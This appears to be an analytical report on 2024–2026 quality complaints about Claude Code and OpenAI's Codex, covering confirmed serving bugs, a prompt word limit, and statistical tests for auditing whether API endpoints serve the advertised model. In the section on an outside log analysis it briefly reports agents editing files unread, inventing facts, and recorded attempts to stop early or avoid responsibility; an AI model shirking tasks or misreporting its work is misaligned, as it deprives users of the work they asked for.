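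A bug made it remove reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The bug also increased the load that the change was meant to reduce. Each deletion invalidated part of the cache, so the server had to process text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

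The company had given a different explanation in early April. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that product lead Lydia Hallie said the main causes were tighter limits at peak hours and the cost of very long sessions. According to The Decoder, Hallie also advised users to turn off extended thinking when it wasn't necessary. By then, Claude Code was discarding reasoning that some users needed.

Users were the first to notice this fault. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the problem. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released the fix on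 10 April. When engineers later had models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the fault when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Some people normally work by returning to idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case. The programmer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open and estimated that he sent more prompts to them than to new ones. Tests that start a fresh session, run one task and end would never trigger the fault, however many were run.

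### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which Anthropic found made it smarter on hard problems but also produced more output tokens. To shorten the output, the company trained the model differently, changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, and added an instruction to the system prompt. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

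The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing and went live with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A word limit can affect more than style, because what the model writes between tool calls becomes input to later steps. If it stops recording what it has checked or plans to do next, later steps lack that information. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published one and says only that the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

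One Reddit user reported that the word limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, according to InfoQ. The user wrote a program that reminded Claude to check its sources before each edit, and said the output improved. Extra checking could improve the output with or without a word limit, so this doesn't show that the limits had lowered quality.

It is doubtful that users could have identified a 3% loss by themselves in four days. An outside tracker couldn't have done so either. Marginlab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code and publishes the pass rate. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the change must reach these sizes to count as statistically significant:

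| Tasks | Smallest significant change |
|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8% |
| 350 (one week) | 4.8% |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3% |

By the same scaling, detecting a 3% drop would take 800 to 900 tasks, or about 17 days of testing, but the instruction was in use for four days. If Anthropic had not reviewed its prompt line by line, the drop could have gone unnoticed for weeks.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It will also gradually roll out any change that could make Claude less intelligent, as Microsoft does at Bing.

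### Laurenzo's 6,852 sessions

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. On 2 April, Laurenzo filed a complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic collects reports about Claude Code. Its title was "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The complaint drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. The GitHub account did not carry Laurenzo's name, but Laurenzo had linked to it on LinkedIn three weeks earlier, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

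The complaint analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. A text by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, contains the same totals and gives the results in full:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
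| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break the surrounding code, so the pattern fits the complaints. Claude's reasoning also seems to have become shorter. Most of it was hidden from mid-March, but each block has a signature whose length correlates with the length of the reasoning (0.97 in 7,146 cases). The estimated median length of the reasoning fell from 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month and 560 in early March.

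Most of this decline came before 4 March, when the first of Anthropic's three changes took effect. Claude read 5.2 files per edit in the week of 9 February and 2.8 a week later. The data end on 1 April, so they cover only the first week of the caching bug and none of the period with the word limits. The three changes can therefore explain only the later part of the decline, although InfoQ writes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes.

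Cherny suggested an earlier cause in a reply on GitHub, which bcherny also posted on Hacker News. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. The baseline for reasoning length ended the day before, so the comparison may be partly between two models, or between two ways of allotting reasoning.

Cherny also objected that Claude Code had only stopped displaying the reasoning, which could mislead anyone who analysed the stored files. This doesn't explain the whole result, because the estimated length of the reasoning had dropped before the display changed. It also doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files.

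A few hours later, Cherny described five sessions that another user had submitted. All had run at high effort, so the lower default hadn't caused the problem. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to those turns and suggested switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had submitted the sessions still got poor results. Anthropic's April report doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so its list of three causes may be incomplete.

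The analysis has other weaknesses. Claude wrote the text, apparently from one person's logs on four projects, and most of the detailed records for January were lost. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, when the author was still satisfied. Such large swings during the good period make later ones hard to interpret.

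The author also ran more agents at once in March, five to ten or more compared with one to three in February, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Some of the extra requests were probably retries after mistakes, but a person who supervises ten agents also gives each less guidance. Recorded attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility rose from zero to 173, but the count comes from a program that the author wrote in response to the problem, so the zero may mean only that the program didn't exist yet.

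If Anthropic had reduced reasoning to shed load, reasoning should have been shorter at busy hours. After 8 March, however, its estimated median length was 589 characters during working hours on the US west coast and 485 in the evening and at night. According to the text, low values at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. were signs of rationing, and reasoning length had begun to vary much more from hour to hour. The highest hourly median was 8.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before.

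That increase depends on hours with very little data. The highest value, at 1 a.m., comes from 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest, at 6 a.m., from 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is again 2.6. People may also do different work in the evening, which would change the length of the reasoning if the model sets that length itself. The logs therefore don't show that Anthropic rationed reasoning by load.

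Other measurements add little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Nolan also cites tests by the company Veracode that found almost no change: Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

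### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude reason less because it was short of hardware. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) lists several reasons for the suspicion: demand had risen steeply, the service had suffered outages, and the company had tightened usage limits at peak hours and announced fewer large data-centre deals than some competitors. OpenAI's revenue chief, who had a competitor's interest in saying so, claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity.

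Anthropic denied that the shortage had caused the decline in quality. It told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", but that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company also denied that the lower default effort was related to limited computing power or to Mythos, a larger model it was then testing.

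More evidence of a shortage emerged in May. Gergely's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something closer to 80-fold. Anthropic had just rented a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs from SpaceX. At the same time, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers. The usage limits, at least, clearly depended on capacity.

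Anthropic restored the high effort default about a month before it announced the new data centre, and gave Opus 4.7 a still higher default while capacity was tight. This timing suggests that a lack of hardware was not the main reason for the March change. But customers were cancelling subscriptions, which may have left the company little choice but to reverse it.

Outsiders can't tell which motive led to each change, because the same change can serve several. Shorter reasoning, for example, reduces the user's wait, makes the user's allowance last longer and saves the provider computing power. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had pruned idle sessions to save money and that latency was "a convenient excuse". Anthropic mentions both a faster return to the session and a lower cost to the user. No published evidence shows that load triggered any of the three changes.

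Anthropic confirmed in its report that it had shipped two changes that did unintended harm and one that users rejected, so many people had noticed a real decline. A week earlier, Axios had also raised the possibility that people were simply getting used to Claude and noticing more of its flaws, which may explain some complaints. Nolan reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the earlier responses and still doubted that Anthropic had found every fault.

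### Smaller models and shorter replies in 2024

Anthropic had openly given some users a weaker model before, during infrastructure failures. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on 3.5 Sonnet and 3 Opus* (2024) records a fault at an infrastructure provider on 8 August 2024. The company switched free users of its chat service, claude.ai, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Haiku, moved them back when the errors subsided, and returned them to Haiku when the errors resumed at about 19:00 UTC.

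That wasn't enough, and by 21:45 Anthropic had shut out free users. It let them back in about half an hour later and restored 3.5 Sonnet within another hour. On 29 October 2024, Anthropic again switched free users to Haiku because of errors, according to a copy of its status messages in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2024). Both times, it announced the switch on its status page during the incident, but users who didn't check the page could easily have missed it.

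There is weaker evidence that claude.ai also shortened its replies at busy times. In *Claude's Quality is Dropping*, an undated post probably from late 2024, Schmalbach complains of being forced into "concise mode" because of "high capacity". If that is accurate, this load-triggered degradation was visibly labelled, so users could see why an answer was short and ask again later. The word limits of April 2026, however, were in a system prompt that most users never saw.

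## Complaints of secret downgrading in 2025: Claude and Codex

In the summer of 2025, programmers accused Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude. That autumn, OpenAI faced the same accusation over its coding agent, Codex. Both companies investigated and published their findings. Anthropic confirmed three faults that had made answers worse, while OpenAI found several small problems and no large one. Neither company reported lowering quality to save computing power.

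### Grounds for suspicion

By late August, developers were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some speculated that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the model.

Anthropic was short of capacity that summer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, on "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August". New usage limits for Claude Code followed on 28 August. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) suggested that Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and broken something, or deliberately lowered quality to manage load and then lied about it. The post demanded the routing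 percentages and the exact time of each change.

Anthropic admitted the faults in stages. On 29 August, it announced that some answers from Opus 4.1, then its top model, had been worse between 25 and 28 August. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put the duration at 56.5 hours and added that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic's status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), described two more faults, in smaller models. Anthropic published its full account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), on 17 September.

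### Short requests on long-context servers

On 12 August, Claude Sonnet 4 began accepting prompts of up to a million tokens, five times the previous limit, according to Willison's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025). Anthropic had set up separate servers for such prompts. From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests to these servers, which gave worse answers.

Anthropic hasn't explained why the answers were worse. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, Kellogg (2025) presumes that the long-context servers ran a differently trained version of the model. Another possibility is that the servers rescaled token positions to fit long texts, which can lower quality on short ones.

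At first, the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributes requests among servers (load balancing), which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

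The overall share says little about what any one user experienced. If the software chose a server for each request independently, a user who sent 100 requests at the 0.8% rate would have a 55% chance of at least one misrouted request:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.55

But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. Keeping a conversation on one server probably lets Anthropic reuse its KV cache. The table shows the effect for 1,000 users who send 100 requests each, assuming that a session never changes servers.

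| Routing | Users with a misrouted request | Average misrouted requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each request | 552 | 1.4 |
| Sticky, five sessions of 20 requests | 39 | 20 |
| Sticky, one session of 100 requests | 8 | 100 |

All three cases produce about 800 misrouted requests. Most people would get an occasional poor answer with independent routing, whereas sticky routing would give a few people a whole session of poor answers while colleagues using the same model saw nothing wrong.

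Anthropic reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. This is a share of users, not of answers, so a person with one misrouted message counts the same as a person with hundreds. The figure comes from Anthropic's own logs, but it is plausible. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 45 requests per user would be enough to affect 30% of users, and 500 would affect 98%. A coding agent sends many requests for each task, so sticky routing probably explains why 70% of users had no misrouted messages.

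Customers who used Claude through other companies were much less affected. On Amazon's Bedrock, the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004%.

### Foreign characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its TPUs, Google's chips for running AI models. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

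This was the fault behind the announcement of 29 August. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. According to IsDown's copy of the announcement, Anthropic often changes its serving software to improve efficiency and throughput, but always intends to keep quality the same.

### Losing the likeliest token

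The remaining fault was in the step that chooses the next token. Claude normally picks at random from a shortlist, giving likelier tokens a better chance. To keep out nonsense, the software builds the shortlist by adding tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999.

Sorting the whole vocabulary for every token takes time, especially since Anthropic splits each model across dozens of chips that have to exchange their results. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most likely tokens but may miss some of them.

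*A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* describes the basic algorithm. It divides the scores into equal chunks, takes the highest from each chunk and sorts only those. A token is missed if a likelier one happens to be in the same chunk. With 1,000 chunks and tokens spread among them at random, the chance of missing the token ranked r is approximately

1 − 0.999^(r − 1)

This comes to 3.8% for the 40th token, 0.1% for the second and zero for the first. The most likely token always has the highest score in its chunk, so the algorithm can't miss it when it works correctly.

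In August 2025, a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the software drop the most likely token. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results. A closing bracket, for example, might have a 0.99 probability of being the next token in a piece of code. If it is missing from the shortlist, the model has to output a different token, and the code may no longer run.

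An earlier repair had hidden this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose it. This happened because Claude calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32. In this 16-bit format, for example, 0.6010 is rounded to 0.6016. If one step records 0.6016 as the highest probability and the next step compares tokens with that value at 32 bits, the token with 0.6010 falls below it and is dropped.

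Anthropic's engineers added a workaround that also happened to mask the top-k bug. On 26 August 2025, they fixed the precision problem itself and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on factors such as which operations ran just before or whether debugging tools were on. The test code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. According to the source code of JAX (2021), the programming library that contains the operation, only TPUs use the fast approximation, while other chips sort the scores.

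While investigating, Anthropic found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow on TPUs, so it switched to the exact version despite a small loss of efficiency.

Batch size played a role in the fault, and with continuous batching it depends on how many requests are in progress, so the fault may have been more common at some levels of load than at others. Users could then have seen quality change with the time of day even though nobody had planned it. Anthropic hasn't published hourly figures that would show whether this happened.

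### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its normal checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial with a small group of users. These checks missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limit which conversations engineers can read, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback.

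Misrouting is hard to detect from the average failure rate. Suppose it raises the failure rate of the affected tasks from 10% to 20%. The table shows how many tasks a tester would need in each period, before and after the fault began, for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

| Share of tasks misrouted | Overall failure rate | Tasks needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.08% | 2.2 million |
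| 16% | 11.6% | 5,900 |
| 100% (a user stuck on the wrong server) | 20% | 200 |

Some users were therefore in a much better position than Anthropic to notice the fault. But they couldn't know that others were unaffected, and the reports Anthropic received seemed to contradict one another. When negative reports surged on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

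Anthropic said it would use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. On Hacker News, Mike Hearn pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check individual pieces of code automatically. As InfoQ reports, he noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only prints its output. An automatic test could supply known probabilities and check that the most likely token stays on the shortlist. It wouldn't need thousands of tasks, but it would have to try many batch sizes to find a fault like this one.

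### "We never reduce model quality"

In its account of the faults, Anthropic states that it never makes its models worse "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In the notice of 9 September, the company had said more cautiously that it never does so "intentionally".

The technical details support the claim that these were accidents. Each fault has a start date, a mechanism and a fix, and anyone with access to a TPU could try to reproduce the compiler bug with the published code. Dropping the most likely token or inserting Thai characters also saves no computing power. Still, two of the three faults involved optimisations meant to make Claude run faster, so users who suspected that cheaper serving had made the answers worse were partly right about the cause.

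The word "never" also needs a narrow reading, because Anthropic openly moved free users to a smaller model during failures in 2024 and lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 to shorten waits. The statement is most plausible if it means that anyone who requests a particular model gets that model, with its normal settings, however busy the servers are.

Outsiders can't confirm even that much from a list of faults, because a company could have three bugs and a hidden policy at the same time. Their audits can detect a change in the answers, but not the reason for it. They also can't check the routing percentages, and Anthropic didn't say how many requests the corrupted tokens or the top-k bug affected, or how much worse the misrouted answers were. Kellogg appreciated the details but thought Anthropic owed customers more, whereas Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, was "really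 glad" to see so much.

### OpenAI's search for a large fault

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a problem in its main product metrics or its own use of Codex, but assigned engineers to investigate full time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported the results on 31 October.

The team first updated the feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. All OpenAI staff switched to the same set-up as customers. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and planned to remove 80 more. A separate group spent a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

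The team also trained statistical models to relate user retention, hour by hour, to the model, software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription type. It then ran evaluations on each type of hardware and on every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards. These are the main problems it found:

| Problem | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware | Slightly worse performance | Removed from service |
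| Repeated compaction | Results got worse with each summary of the conversation | Better summaries and a warning to users |
| Failed file edits | The model sometimes deleted a file and created it again, which was risky if something interrupted it | Planned limits on such edits |
| Long-running commands | The model kept retrying with longer time limits | Planned improvements to future models |
| Bug in constrained sampling | Answers switched language in mid-sentence | Fix within days |

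Constrained sampling makes a model's output follow a required format by ruling out tokens that would break it. The bug made the model continue from token sequences unlike those in its training. One answer changed from English to Korean halfway through. The team estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Several suspicions proved groundless. Neither web search nor two months of prompt changes had lowered quality. The engineers reviewed more than 100 changes to the interface between Codex and the model and found two extra line breaks in the requests, which had no effect. Overall latency had improved, despite users' complaints of long waits.

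According to Tibo, the team found no large fault that would explain a consistent decline, and the complaints more likely came from a combination of small faults and changes in how people used Codex. For example, a growing share of sessions involved compaction, and people were connecting more external tools. Compaction shortens the prompt, but Codex compacted sessions when the context window was nearly full, not when the servers were busy.

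The published findings include no time-of-day effect. This is only weak evidence against load-triggered degradation, because the statistical models predicted whether people kept using Codex, not whether its answers were correct. A programmer may use Codex for longer because it keeps getting the task wrong.

### A slowdown that the investigation missed

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI released a version of Codex with a new security measure. When Codex started, it deleted settings that tell other programs where to find certain software libraries. On some computers, the tools that Codex launched could no longer find the fast math or GPU libraries and used slow ones without showing an error.

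In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch describes tracing the fault and reporting it on 8 January 2026. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. OpenAI corrected the fault on 9 January, 100 days after the faulty release. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanked the developer.

The October investigation had covered the faulty versions, which began with 0.43, but the slowdown occurred only on computers with particular library set-ups. The model's answers were no worse, but its tools could time out. These timeouts may explain some of the retries that OpenAI attributed to the model's persistence, although nobody has shown that they do.

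In February 2026, another user found direct evidence of a model switch. Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different, so the user turned on its logs, which showed that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). The probable cause was a safety measure rather than a shortage of capacity. The measure was meant for accounts suspected of cyber abuse but had wrongly flagged some users.

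### How well complaints track faults

Complaints can increase without a service getting worse. Some users have an unlucky run of failures on any given day, and the number who do grows in proportion to the number of users. Codex was gaining users in autumn 2025, so growth alone would have produced more complaints.

A sudden jump in complaints is stronger evidence of a real decline than a gradual rise, because the number of users rarely doubles overnight. The surge in complaints about Claude that occurred on 29 August coincided with a real change, and users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations detected it.

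Complaints are much less reliable as evidence of causes. Foreign characters appeared in answers from both Claude and Codex, but a faulty optimisation caused them in Claude and the code that enforces an output format caused them in Codex. A user who saw them might just as reasonably have blamed quantisation.

A provider's denial can also be too narrow. When users complained about Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a statement Willison reproduces, that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. The company saw no place where drift could occur. The corrupted tokens and the top-k bug in 2025 came from the software around the model, so checking the model file would not have revealed either.

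Complaints helped most when engineers could trace them. OpenAI's engineers could use its feedback command to identify the hardware that had produced a bad answer, and Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it isolate its bugs. A Reddit post saying that Claude has become stupid may be correct, but engineers can't use it to work out which server to examine.

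## Testing from outside whether an endpoint serves the full model

An outside auditor can check whether a company is serving a cheaper version of an open model by running the model's public weights on rented GPUs and comparing the answers with those from the company's endpoint, the address that receives customers' requests. The test can cost less than a dollar, but auditors have published little on whether the answers differ more at busy hours.

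### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ even if the same model wrote both. An auditor therefore has to check whether the endpoint's answers differ from the full model's by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*.

The main version of the test uses 25 prompts, each with 100 characters of Wikipedia text in one of five languages. The model continues the text for up to 50 tokens. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from the reference weights, or about 250 from each.

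A string kernel, a function that measures how similar two texts are, then compares answers to the same prompt in pairs. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i where yᵢ = y′ᵢ

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages of this count:

MMD = average k between two reference answers + average k between two endpoint answers − 2 × average k between a reference answer and an endpoint answer

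Suppose the reference model answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Lyon" 10%, while the endpoint answers "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" 30%. The probability that two answers match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if both come from the reference model, 0.58 if both come from the endpoint, and 0.66 if one comes from each. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if the endpoint gave each answer as often as the reference model does.

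With only 250 answers from each side, the estimated MMD can be above zero by chance. The auditor can check for this with a permutation test, which involves pooling the answers from both sides, randomly splitting them into two new sets 1,000 times, and calculating the MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. If 12 of the 1,000 splits reach it, the p-value is 0.012.

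With a 5% limit on false alarms, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Many APIs return plain text rather than tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which lowers the test's statistical power. Even then, the test always detected a switch to a different model, except within the Llama family, where it told Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time. This exception matters because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save computing power.

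### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed: four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The team limited false alarms to 1%, so chance would probably explain fewer than one of these failures. The test with Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14 on the most expensive endpoint.

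Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a model from another company.

But a failed test doesn't prove that the answers are worse. Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers. In one example, three of its continuations of a text about a book named the same publisher, while two of the three reference answers named others or none. A provider could cause this by reducing the randomness in word choice, which may help on some tasks. On programming problems, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

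Nor does a failed test prove load shedding. A permanently quantised model, a watermark or a different sampling setting can all cause a failure at any hour, and the team didn't compare results by load. Passing is also weak evidence of full precision. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet its endpoints passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, as the paper discloses.)

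### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may switch models for only a fraction of its requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues mention load balancing as one possible motive, in which the provider sends some requests to a less busy variant when the requested model is busy.

The team had Llama models with 70 billion parameters answer some prompts at full precision and others at 8 bits. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the power of the MMD test fell to about chance level. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when all the answers came from the 8-bit version. That is far below the median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, but their figure also covers watermarks and 4-bit weights, which change the answers more.

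Partial switching is hard to detect because, under the formula, sending a share q of requests to another model shrinks the MMD to q² times its value under a full switch. In the Paris example, an endpoint that uses the other model for one request in five answers "Paris" 86% of the time, and the MMD falls from 0.08 to 0.0032, a factor of 25. Chance variation in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers for the same power, or 6,250 instead of 250.

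The same arithmetic applies to load-triggered degradation. If a provider quantises its model for the busiest fifth of the day, an auditor who samples evenly around the clock gets one quantised answer in five. An auditor who samples only during those busy hours gets only quantised answers, and needs 250 of them.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a method for estimating the share of requests that a reseller of model access switches to a different model, and evaluates it with 16 models.

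Other methods did worse than the MMD test. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 8-bit answers from full-precision ones, but the classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers had been about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart. Asking a model what it is doesn't help either, because models give the correct family name at best and rarely the correct size or precision.

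### Providers that recognise an audit

A dishonest provider could also look for test prompts and send only those to the full model. A test that sends 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages ten times each is easy to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real ChatGPT conversations.

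For every prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers with the reference weights and gets one from the endpoint. The auditor scores each answer based on how highly the reference model ranked its tokens among all possible next tokens. The endpoint's position is the fraction of the 100 reference scores that are lower than its own. If 37 are lower, the position is 0.37.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, every position is equally likely, so the positions for 100 prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A statistic called Cramér–von Mises measures how uneven they are:

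ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

n is the number of prompts, and rᵢ is the ith smallest position. If the positions were spread perfectly evenly, rᵢ would equal (2i − 1)/(2n).

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests using 100 endpoint answers for each. They varied the share of answers that came from a quantised model between 0% and 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that detected every switch, however rare, would score close to 1.

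| Model | Rank test, 4-bit | MMD test, 4-bit | Rank test, 8-bit | MMD test, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test detected 4-bit versions better than the other test did, but neither reliably detected 8-bit versions. People can't tell 8-bit versions from the original in blind comparisons either.

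The team also found a false alarm. The MMD test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time, apparently because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

Ordinary prompts should make an audit harder to recognise, but the team didn't test whether a provider could still identify it. The method also needs the model's weights, so it can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. Cai and colleagues consider it more reliable to use trusted execution environments, which are secure hardware that can prove which model it ran, but this would require the provider's cooperation.

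### Resellers of closed models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services and queried the official APIs for comparison.

The study's main method, fingerprinting, is to send selected questions to an endpoint and find the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model poorly. At two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

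In a controlled trial, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5% of those serving a different one, while the MMD test missed 18.67%. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller is unlikely to make that change to save money, so some of the matches may be wrong.

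The largest loss of quality was with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but about 37% through the three resellers, although fingerprinting identified the right model at all three. The cause is unknown, but an endpoint can evidently run the advertised model, or something very similar, and still give much worse answers.

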